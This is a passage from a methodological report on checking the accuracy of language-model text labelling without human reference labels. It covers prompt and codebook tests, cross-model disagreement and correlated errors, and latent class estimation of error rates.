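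Liu's other task shows how a run can be stable but wrong. The models graded 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Liu scored each grade by its distance from the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the largest possible error. Across all 20 prompts, GPT-4o mini scored between 0.755 and 0.770, which Liu calls "stubborn consistency". But the dataset contains equal numbers of statements at each grade, so if the steps are evenly spaced, giving every statement the same middle grade would be perfectly stable and score 0.70.

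The models gave exactly the right grade only about 30% of the time, and the grades from any two prompts matched on only 46% to 71% of the statements. Most of the stability was in the distance score, which gives partial credit for near misses. An auditor should therefore compare the labels themselves as well as any average built from them.

Taking a majority vote over several wordings removes much of the inconsistency. With ten wordings in each vote, agreement on the question task rose from 71% to about 95%, and accuracy also improved. But voting can't remove an error that most of the wordings share, and Liu warns that it may reinforce one. Voting also makes a run look better on this check, so the auditor should compare the individual wordings before combining them.

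A rewording test works only if the new wording means the same as the old. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked a model which of two business models was more likely to succeed. Replacing words with synonyms shifted the answers by about 3 percentage points, well within what chance could produce, but restructuring the sentence shifted them by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings. Asking for an environmental activist's view instead of a founder's shifted them by 85 points, but this is weak evidence of instability because an activist and a founder could reasonably disagree. All the results come from a single pair of descriptions, so the shifts may be larger or smaller for other texts. Camuffo and colleagues recommend at least three rewordings. Someone who knows the codebook should approve them before the run.

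Political scientists also change prompts in ways they expect to help. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested six open models on four political science tasks. One task was to judge whether sentences from European Parliament speeches present the effects of climate change as near or distant. Telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist cut its F1 on that task from 0.57 to 0.23, while asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 0.64. When the task was to judge the tone of economic news, the same request cut DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.71 to 0.47.

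Adding worked examples also had mixed effects, raising DeepSeek R1's score on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68 but lowering the average scores of the two strongest models by 0.03 to 0.04. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The models ran with randomness switched on, and only about 112 of the 1,037 climate sentences mentioned environmental effects, so parts of the climate score rest on few texts.

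McLaren and colleagues advise researchers to fix the prompt in advance and test it on human-labelled texts that they did not use to develop it. Without such texts, the agency can see that a setting changes the labels but not whether it improves them. Keeping the setting whose results look most plausible would be a mistake, because it would bias the count towards what the agency expects.

### Testing whether the model uses the definitions

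Two projects can define the same word differently. Halterman and Keith give the example of two protest datasets, one that includes rallies in support of a person or policy and one that excludes them. A model that relied on the everyday meaning of "protest" would label these rallies the same way for both and be wrong for at least one. The order and wording checks would not reveal this, because the everyday meaning stays the same in every run. The remaining three codebook tests target this problem.

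For the exclusion-rule test, Halterman and Keith added a note to a category: "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant." They also added a remark about supporting elephants to the text. Of the four combinations with and without each addition, the model should rule out the category's label only when both are present.

| | Original text | Text that mentions elephants |
|---|---|---|
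| Original codebook | Original label | Original label |
| Codebook with the elephant rule | Original label | A different label |

A model that ignores the rule keeps the original label in the bottom right cell. A model that the elephants distract may change it in the top right. Halterman and Keith needed reference labels because they required a correct answer in all four cells. Both models they tested did poorly. Without reference labels, an auditor can still check that the label changes in the bottom right cell and stays the same in the other three. Passing would show that the model can apply an arbitrary rule, although it might still overlook the codebook's real exclusions.

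The generic-label test replaces meaningful label names with generic ones but keeps the definitions. If "complaint" becomes LABEL_1, a model that follows the definition should still find the complaints. The swapped-label test reassigns the names to different definitions. If the codebook now gives the name "aid" to the definition of a threat, the model should label a report of a threat "aid". Halterman and Keith found that their models did worse on both tests than with the original names. Mistral-7B improved when they removed the definitions from one version of the codebook, which also suggests that it was relying on the names.

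He and colleagues found the same pattern with their richer codebook. Weighted F1 was 0.519 with generic names and 0.081 with swapped names, and the second score is about what guessing among 15 categories would achieve. But they warn that these results do not isolate the effect of familiar names. They renamed the entries but left some original names in the instructions and in other categories' definitions. The swapped version also kept the original sample answers, so the prompts contained contradictory instructions. An auditor who runs these tests should replace the names everywhere in the prompt.

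Even a clean renaming test is weaker evidence than a reordering test, because a well-chosen name can give the model useful information that the definition leaves out. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, ran a version of the renaming test with Llama 3.3 70B. Anonymous names made little difference with a codebook about politicians claiming credit. With the Pakistan codebook, the model did better on the category "Other" when it could see the name. Tai and Li treat such a difference as a reason to look more closely at the name, not as proof that the name is good or bad.

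### Rebuilding the text from its label

A very different check asks whether the label captures enough of the text to rebuild something like it. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a staff working paper from the US Federal Reserve, sets out the procedure:

1. The model labels a text, for example as "negative".
2. The model writes 100 new texts to fit that label, following a broad description of the original's subject, length and style.
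3. An embedding model turns every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the auditor measures how close the new texts are to the original.
4. The auditor repeats the comparison many times with a newly written "negative" text in place of the original. This shows how close the texts should be when the label is right.

If *y* is the original text, *b* its label and *f*(*b*)ᵢ the *i*-th text that the model writes for that label, the measure of closeness is

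τ = (1/*N*) × Σ cos(*y*, *f*(*b*)ᵢ),

where cos is the cosine similarity between two texts' lists of numbers and *N* is the number of new texts. The label fails if τ falls below the 5th percentile of the values from step 4.

Using a model to check itself is risky, so Hansen requires two properties before the result counts. The first, "annotation backtranslation", means that when the model labels its own texts, it must choose the label it wrote each one for, at least 90% of the time in the experiments. The second, separation, means that texts written for different labels must differ in meaning. Without separation, the model could write nearly the same text for every label, and a wrong label would pass as easily as a right one.

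Hansen tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five financial texts. Its positive, neutral and negative labels passed for all five, though one scored 0.623, just above the cutoff of 0.620. On a five-point scale, two of the texts failed backtranslation. The model had labelled them "mostly negative", but when it wrote new texts meant to be mostly negative, it gave that label to only 5% and 7% of them. The method also caught the model wrongly saying that a passage from a bank's annual report discussed investments.

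The separation test, as Hansen describes it, will almost always pass. The auditor measures how similar the texts for one label are to the texts for another, then repeats the same measurement to set the cutoff at the 95th percentile. The original result will usually fall below that cutoff, and so pass, whether or not the two sets of texts differ. In the detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, every separation test passed. One compared "negative" with "mostly negative" texts about a news article. Their average similarity was 0.621, higher than the 0.605 between the real article and the texts rebuilt from its own label. A better cutoff would come from the similarity among texts written for the same label.

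Even with a working separation test, the method would still be circular. Hansen concedes that it can't detect one case. If the model swaps positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes texts to match a label, every label is wrong and every test still passes. Hansen considers this highly unlikely because the two mistakes would have to match.

A milder version is much more plausible. Suppose the agency's codebook counts only comments about its own services as complaints, while the model counts any angry comment. When asked to write complaints, the model will write angry comments about all sorts of things. It will label them as complaints, so backtranslation holds, and they will differ from its non-complaints, so separation holds. A real comment that is angry about some other organisation will resemble these generated complaints, so its wrong label will pass. Hansen defends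 the method by pointing out that a language model uses the same parameters to recognise a category and to write examples of it, but this also makes its mistakes in the two tasks likely to match.

The auditor can make this check less circular by reading 20 of the generated complaints alongside the codebook. If some are not complaints under the codebook's rules, the auditor has found a misunderstanding without labelling any real comments.

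Hansen also ran the method on 200 sentences of financial news that people had already labelled. For 34 of them the required properties did not hold, so the method gave no result. The other 166 divide as follows:

| | Passed | Failed | Share that passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model's label matches the human label | 104 | 26 | 80% |
| Model's label differs from the human label | 21 | 15 | 58% |

Labels that people agreed with passed more often, but more than half of the others passed too. A pass multiplies the odds that people would agree with the label by only about 1.4. Some of the human labels may be wrong, as Hansen argues. For example, all the annotators marked a report of 30 million euros in restructuring costs as neutral, although it could well affect a share price. Even so, a pass is too weak as evidence to replace human labels.

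The method also needs hundreds of model calls for each text, so the agency could afford it only for a sample. Content moderators may be unable to use it for hate speech, because a model that recognises hate speech may refuse to write any.

### After a failed check

The natural response to a failed check is to edit the prompt and try again. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 people did this without reference labels to show whether they were making progress. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved label accuracy.

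Finding out why the labels changed is more useful. Tai and Li read five to ten texts for each kind of error alongside the relevant codebook entries, then decide whether the fault lies with the model, the codebook or the reference labels. Their full procedure starts from labelled texts, but an auditor who has none can use the same method to examine the texts whose labels changed.

In the credit-claiming codebook, Tai and Li found two rules that could conflict. One put statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do in the category "Descriptive", while the other allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions, so a statement that did both fitted two categories. In the Pakistan codebook, the entry for "Assassination" covered bodies found with bullet wounds, even without any sign that the killer had targeted the victim. After Tai and Li clarified that entry and the one for "Other",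 Llama 3.3's F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on texts they had not used to make the changes.

A codebook revision that helps one model can hurt another. When Tai and Li revised the credit-claiming codebook to suit a different model, Gemma 4, its F1 for the revised category rose by 0.044, but Llama 3.3's fell by 0.029. If the agency changes its codebook or model, it should therefore rerun the checks with the new combination, on comments it did not read while making the changes.

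## What agreement and disagreement between models show

The checks so far compare a model with itself. An auditor can also give the same texts and codebook to a second model and compare the labels. Many labelling projects then accept every label the models agree on and ask people to review the rest. This works only if the models rarely make the same mistake.

### The least error that disagreement allows

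With two categories, exactly one model is wrong about each item on which they disagree. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two models' error rates, *D* the share of items on which they disagree, and *B* the share on which both are wrong. Every error either causes a disagreement or coincides with the other model's error, so

*p*₁ + *p*₂ = *D* + 2*B*.

*B* cannot be negative, so the average error rate is at least *D*/2, the same minimum as for two runs of one model. If the agency in the comment run has a second model label all 1,000,000 comments, and the two models disagree on 42,000, their average error rate is at least 2.1%. With more than two categories, the models can disagree and both be wrong, so the minimum still holds but may be further below the true average error rate.

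The minimum applies only to the average across the two models. One could have made all 42,000 errors and the other none. Disagreement also sets no useful maximum on errors, since two models with identical labels could both be wrong about a tenth of the comments.

### How often both models are wrong

The size of *B* depends on how strongly the models' errors go together. Let *E*₁ be 1 for each item the first model gets wrong and 0 for the others, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second model. The average of *E*₁ × *E*₂ is *B*, so the covariance of the two is *B* − *p*₁*p*₂. Their correlation *r* is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1−*p*₂)). Rearranging gives

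*B* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap we would expect if the models' errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap that occurs because both models tend to err on the same items.

The model in the comment run is wrong about 4.4% of comments. If the second model has the same error rate, the result depends on *r*:

| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Models disagree | Error rate inferred by assuming independence |
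|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.2% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The last column shows the error rate an auditor would infer by assuming that errors are independent and solving *D* = 2*p*(1−*p*) for *p*. The true error rate is 4.4% in every row, but the inferred rate falls as the models share more errors, because they disagree less. At a correlation of 0.5, the inferred rate is 2.1%, almost the same as the minimum possible rate, which is half the disagreement rate, because independent models with low error rates are hardly ever wrong together.

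Now suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the agency pays people to review every disagreement, and they always decide correctly. At three minutes a comment, the 42,000 disagreements take 2,100 hours. The reviewers correct 21,000 of the first model's 44,000 errors. Both models labelled the other 23,000 comments wrongly, so no reviewer sees them.

Agreement is also weaker evidence that a label is correct for the rarer category. If the second model makes as many false alarms and misses as the first, and the errors they share split between false alarms and misses in the same proportion, both models would label about 79,000 of the same comments as complaints. About 21% of these would not be complaints. Of the 879,000 comments that both models label "not a complaint", only 0.7% would be wrongly labeled.

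### Evidence on shared errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions with known answers. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. Picking wrong options at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

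Part of this overlap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which could mislead people too. That doesn't help an auditor, because the models still agree on a wrong answer. The effect on labelling depends on the number of categories. If two models using a codebook with many categories agreed on 60% of the items they both got wrong, the other 40% would show up as disagreements. With two categories there is only one wrong label, so the models agree whenever both are wrong.

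More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more of this agreement, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer or an architecture mattered more, at about 7 points each. So choosing two highly accurate models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent.

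Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, as an auditor might use a strong model to grade a cheap one. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, because shared mistakes counted as correct. The formula above shows that, for a task with two categories, measured accuracy is too high whenever the labelling model shares more than half of the grading model's errors. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, it shares 52% of them, so its measured accuracy is 95.8%, slightly above its true accuracy of 95.6%.

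### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer for each pair. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, depending on the two models.

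To convert this into a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With nine models and *r* = 0.39, the effective number is 2.2. Adding more models can't raise it above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. For the agency's two models, with *r* = 0.5, it is 1.3.

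The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where the nine made their errors independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while we would expect fewer than one such pair if their errors were independent. They all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these pairs and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22.

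None of the obvious remedies worked. Using only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.9, and so did asking the models to reason step by step. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature made almost no difference. The effective number was 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

Ambiguous questions may account for some of this. Kohli drew equal numbers of sentence pairs with low, medium and high disagreement among people, so some of the models' "errors" were answers that many people also gave. However, the effective number was still only 2.7 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Most of the nine models are at least a generation old, so the correlation between current models may differ.

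With three or more models, the correlations between each pair do not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the items, and any two of them make errors independently. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the items or on none, depending on how the third model's errors line up with those of the other two. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true gap could be much smaller or larger, but the result is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that a large panel will catch every error.

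Models of different designs can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The models judged 5,003 cases, such as whether a student's chemistry answer met one criterion of a marking scheme. On the errors the decision model Jev made most confidently, the language models gave the same verdict as Jev 96% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed about 50% of the time. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

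This weakens a common money-saving arrangement, in which a cheap model labels everything and passes the items it is unsure about to a more expensive one. These arrangements did cut costs, but even with the best cutoff for "unsure", chosen with hindsight, they beat the best single model by at most 2.7 percentage points. On most criteria with graded levels, nearly all the models gave lower scores than the human raters, who may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore come from gaps in the instructions, which would mislead any model the auditor added.

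### Proving shared errors with contradictory claims

An auditor doesn't need reference labels to prove that models share some errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired claims so that exactly one of each pair was true, such as that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both must have made the same error.

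Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In six of those pairs, they also both accept the true claim. From these six shared contradictions, the auditor knows that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so the auditor cannot use the check to tell them from correct ones.

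The 15 open-weight models in the study, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, often made consistent errors of this kind. Judged by the models' written answers, the contradictions revealed 71–98% of the shared errors, partly because many models tended to say yes to everything. Adjusting for that tendency lowered the range to 30–78%. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the contradictions proved only 2–11% to be false.

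The agency could ask two models whether a comment "is a complaint" and, separately, whether it "is not a complaint". If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, but the error may be in the second answer, so the stored label may still be right. The test therefore shows which comments both models answer inconsistently, but does not give a minimum number of wrong labels in the run. It would also miss a comment that both models consistently mistake for a complaint because of its angry tone.

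Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether models from different families share fewer errors than models from the same family. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

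The gain was small partly because these models made so many errors that chance alone would produce about half of the overlap. Models that make fewer errors overlap much less by chance. In the comment run, where both models had an error rate of 4.4%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut shared errors by about a quarter, from 1.7% of comments to 1.3%. So the agency should still prefer a second model from another family if it is as accurate as the alternatives. In Kohli's panel, though, errors were only slightly more correlated in pairs from the same family than in other pairs (about 0.44 against 0.39), and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families.

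### Errors that come from the shared pipeline

Models in the same run also share a codebook, a prompt and a script, and a flaw in any of these can make them all fail at once. If the agency's script cut off every comment after 500 words, no model could find a complaint that appeared after that point.

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, measured shared errors in a real run. Four open models read passages from 15,600 annual reports by US companies to identify which reports state a numerical debt covenant, a limit in a loan agreement such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Keyword rules selected the passages, typically about 12% of a document, and all four models received the same passages and prompt. Fixed rules then discarded some of their answers.

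Gun first changed the rule for whether to count covenants in loan contracts attached to a report or only those in the report itself. Counting the attachments raised the share of reports with a covenant, initially 20–22%, by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model. But the share of reports on which two models disagreed, about 6%, changed by at most 0.3 points. The rule also affected the measured growth in the share of reports with a covenant since the early 2000s, which was about 13 points under the narrow rule and less than 8 under the broad one. The four models agreed about the trend under either rule, so their agreement could not show which rule was right.

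The usual agreement statistics, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, were no better guide. Both adjust for agreement expected by chance. When the attachments counted, kappa rose for all six pairs of models and AC1 fell for all six. The amount of disagreement hardly changed, so both shifts came mostly from the higher share of positive labels.

To estimate the errors that all four models shared, Gun had two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read 420 of the reports in full, including the attachments:

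| Labels from the four models | Reports read | Reports with a covenant limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| All four said yes | 140 | 138 |
| Models disagreed | 60 | 48 |
| All four said no | 220 | 16 |

After weighting by group size and adding 50 shared misses found in another check, Gun estimated that about 5% of the unanimous "no" labels were wrong, with an error range of 2.5% to 9.2%. About one in eight reports with a covenant limit was missed by all four models.

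All 16 misses in the table came from something the models shared, so replacing any of the models would not have fixed them. In five cases, the keyword rules had not selected the relevant passage. In eight, the prompt had not asked for that kind of clause, although Gun's definition included it. In two, the limit was a formula, which a later rule discarded because it was not a single number. In the remaining case, all four models had found the limit, but a rule rejected their quotations because the sentence ran across a page break and the quotations left out the page number.

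The readers were also language models, so they may have missed some limits that the four models also missed. Gun labelled 40 clauses without seeing their answers. Thirty of these clauses had a settled answer, and Gun agreed with it on 24, disagreed on two and was undecided on four. The 5% also depends on the definition. If it counted only standard tests that a borrower must meet at regular dates, about 1% of the unanimous "no" labels would be wrong.

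Reviewing only disagreements would have accepted 89% of the reports without anyone reading them. Before the agency pays for any reading, it should change each rule in its script that it can change without rerunning the models, and count the comments on which both models' labels change together. These changes affect the total but not the amount of disagreement.

### Where disagreement finds errors cheaply

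Disagreement can still be very useful for correcting labels. In the comment run with a correlation of 0.5, the first model is wrong on about half of the 42,000 disputed comments, compared with 4.4% of all comments. Someone reading comments at random would have to read about 478,000 to find as many errors.

Reviewing only the items where models disagree saves less work when they disagree often. In Kohli's study, the majority answer was wrong on 9% of the sentence pairs where the nine models were unanimous and on 37% of the others. Reviewers would have had to check every pair without a unanimous answer, 68% of the total, to reach about 90% of the errors.

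People are also more likely to disagree about texts on which models disagree. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of how well models solve riddles from different cultures, had two language models judge whether answers were correct. Human judges disagreed on 27% of the answers where the two models disagreed, 8.4 times the rate on the other answers. The two models, however, shared about two-thirds of their errors.

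Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern in the political science tasks described earlier. On the seven tasks with the best human agreement, two models picked at random would disagree about 8% of the time on texts where all three coders agreed and 25% of the time on texts where they didn't. The figures were similar on the other seven tasks. They recommend that people read the texts on which models disagree, because these are the most likely to expose gaps in the codebook. They would first exclude any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, since its disagreements may only show that it is weak.

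This supports using disagreement to improve the codebook, as long as the auditor doesn't assume the labels on the remaining texts are correct. A codebook that omits a whole kind of complaint might cause no disagreement, as the unanimous misses in the covenant study show.

A second model can also find errors without producing its own labels. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), Gorbett and Jana had one model answer a question, then had a second model read the question and answer once to score how unlikely the answer was. The lower the probability the second model gives to the words of the answer, the higher the score. For a label that is a single token, such as 1 or 0, the score is 1 divided by the probability the second model gives to that label.

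On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. For the first model's own uncertainty, the figure was 59%, since models are often confident when they are wrong. The results were less clear on trivia questions, where the first model's own uncertainty sometimes worked better. The experiments covered only question answering and arithmetic, with models of at most 8 billion parameters, so an auditor would have to test whether the method works when models apply a codebook.

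The strength of the second model may matter more than disagreement itself. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three models translate 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, into English. Differences between the translations were only a weak sign of errors. Scores from a panel of stronger models that read each passage and its translation were a much better sign. Reviewing the 10% of translations that the panel rated worst would have caught 81.6% of the major errors in a sample of 3,000. Other models had identified those errors with the help of a human translation, but the panel's scores were also the best indicator of errors in 500 items that Metzger judged. A panel of models no stronger than the translators was clearly less useful.

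A more accurate second model limits how many errors the two models can share, because they cannot share more errors than the better one makes. If a stronger model were wrong about 1% of the agency's comments, it could share at most 10,000 of the first model's 44,000 errors, and the disagreements would expose at least 34,000. The disagreement rate would lie within one percentage point of the first model's true error rate, between 3.4% and 5.4%, however correlated the two models' errors were. If the stronger model is too expensive to run on every comment, the agency could use it on a random sample. But the agency needs reference labels to know that the stronger model's error rate is 1%.

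To measure how many errors the two models share, reviewers should read a random selection of the comments on which the models agree, as well as the disagreements. The disagreements can form a separate stratum when the agency draws its audit sample. The selection of agreements cannot be tiny, because if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 2.4% of the agreed labels are wrong, and a random 100 of them would contain no errors about one time in eleven.

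## Estimating error rates with no human labels

If the comments are private or in a language that nobody on the team knows, reviewers cannot read them to find errors the models share, and the agency has only the models' labels. Medical researchers who lack a definitive test usually use a latent class model, which treats the true category as hidden and estimates it, along with each test's error rates, from the pattern of several tests' results. Like a full audit, the method gives a prevalence, a sensitivity and specificity for every rater, and a margin of error for each. The accuracy of these estimates depends on assumptions about how the raters err.

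### How votes can reveal error rates

Suppose three models label all 1,000,000 comments, and each has the comment run's sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 96.5%. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the truth, so that when one model misses a complaint, the others are no more likely to miss it. The votes would then look like this:

| Models voting "complaint" | True complaints | Other comments | Total | Share that are complaints |
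|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 49,130 | 39 | 49,169 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 26,010 | 3,223 | 29,233 | 89.0% |
| 1 | 4,590 | 89,438 | 94,028 | 4.9% |
| 0 | 270 | 827,300 | 827,570 | 0.03% |

The agency sees only the totals, but these limit what the hidden columns can be. Two models that each labelled a random 10% of comments as complaints would agree on about 10,000 of them. Any two of these models agree on 58,913, and if their errors are independent, only the truth can account for the extra 48,913. As a share of all comments, that excess equals

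*p*(1 − *p*)*J*₁*J*₂,

where *p* is the prevalence and *J* is a model's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses. A large excess could come from accurate models or from a prevalence closer to one half, so this equation alone cannot settle either. The way all three models' votes go together supplies another equation, with the value *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)*J*₁*J*₂*J*₃, and the equations together determine *p* and each *J*. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) gives the full solution as explicit formulas.

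Estimating error rates from a single collection requires at least three raters, as Lewis and Torgerson (2012) show in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. Three raters can produce eight patterns of votes, and because the number of items is fixed, seven of the eight counts are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Two raters would give three free counts for five unknowns. Even with three raters, no free counts are left over to test the assumptions, so the fitted values will usually reproduce the votes exactly whether or not the errors are independent.

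Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a version for errors in patient records. It works with any number of categories, because each rater has a full table showing how often it gives each label to items of each true category. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company whose software includes the method, describes the two steps that the algorithm repeats:

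1. The E-step uses the current prevalence and error rates to calculate how likely each item is to belong to each category.
2. The M-step uses those probabilities in place of true labels to recalculate the prevalence and every rater's error rates.

The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", needs a first guess. The share of raters voting for a category is a natural choice, so a comment with two "complaint" votes out of three starts at 67%. In the example, the first M-step gives a prevalence of 10% and a sensitivity of 72.6%. The next E-step raises the two-vote comments to 95% and lowers the one-vote comments from 33% to 17%. The M-step then gives a prevalence of 9.5% and a sensitivity of 76.7%. Further rounds bring the estimates to the true 8% and 85%.

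Two raters are enough if the auditor has two groups of items with different prevalences and each rater has the same error rates in both groups. Hui and Walter (1980) proposed this design in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. The six free counts, three from each group, match the six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

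| Group | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| School district (555 people) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium (1,322 people) | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The two tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% of 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. The agreement is encouraging, but those patients came from the same study that supplied the sanatorium data, and because they all had tuberculosis, they provide no check on false alarms. Hui and Walter considered independence a reasonable assumption for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but it is harder to defend for two skin tests.

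The agency could try this design with two models and its two channels, the website and the phone app. However, the method needs the share of complaints to differ between channels, and in the earlier comparison of the channels it was 8% in both. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can also perform very poorly when the prevalences are similar but not equal. It also requires each model's error rates to be the same in both channels, and that requirement would fail too, because the labelling model's specificity in that example was 98% on the website and 95% in the app.

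Every version of the method also needs raters that do better than chance. The votes in the first table would be the same if 92% of comments were complaints and each model had a sensitivity of 3.5% and a specificity of 15%, because this only swaps the names of the two categories. That is easy to rule out for complaints, but harder for a category that the models may have understood backwards.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

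Language models' errors are correlated. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models. The next table shows what a latent class model that assumes independent errors would estimate for three models in the comment run. The models' true error rates stay fixed, but their errors are correlated because some comments are harder for all three. The left column gives this correlation among comments of the same true category.

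| Correlation between errors | Estimated prevalence | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | Implied error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (the estimates are correct) | 8.0% | 85.0% | 96.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 9.3% | 84.7% | 97.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.4 | 9.8% | 87.6% | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 10.0% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 0.8% |

As in the earlier calculation with two models, the method counts shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. The estimated prevalence also rises back to the 10% that the agency could have gotten from its raw labels alone. At a correlation of 0.4, the method corrects only about a tenth of the overcount.

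The reason is easiest to see when the shared errors have one cause. Suppose 100,000 comments sound like complaints but only 70,000 of them are, while another 10,000 true complaints are among the 900,000 that sound like something else. Each model labels 97.1% of the complaint-sounding comments and 0.32% of the rest as complaints, and the models' slips are independent. Every model then has exactly the error rates of the comment run. A latent class model would fit these votes perfectly and give estimates of 10% for prevalence, 97.1% for sensitivity and 99.7% for specificity. The two groups it finds are real, but they are comments that sound like complaints and comments that don't, rather than the complaints and non-complaints defined in the codebook. Adding ten similar models would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

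### Ten answers from the same model

Asking one model several times is simpler than running several models. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much the extra answers help. Seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether each of 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. People had already labelled these answers. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in all. Of the 250 answers, 150 came from a set in which half are correct, and 100 from a harder set in which fewer are.

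If repeated judgments were independent given the truth, most of the wrong answers would receive roughly the same number of "correct" votes out of ten. In practice, the vote counts clustered at zero and ten. On the easier set, the correlation between judgments of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the survey-sampling formula that Kohli applied to panels, ten judgments then carry as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model under the standard prompt, going from ten judgments to twenty would raise the equivalent number of independent judgments from 1.116 to 1.123. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size or family. At a correlation of 0.8, ten million labels, with ten per answer, would give the agency about as much information as 1.2 million independent ones.

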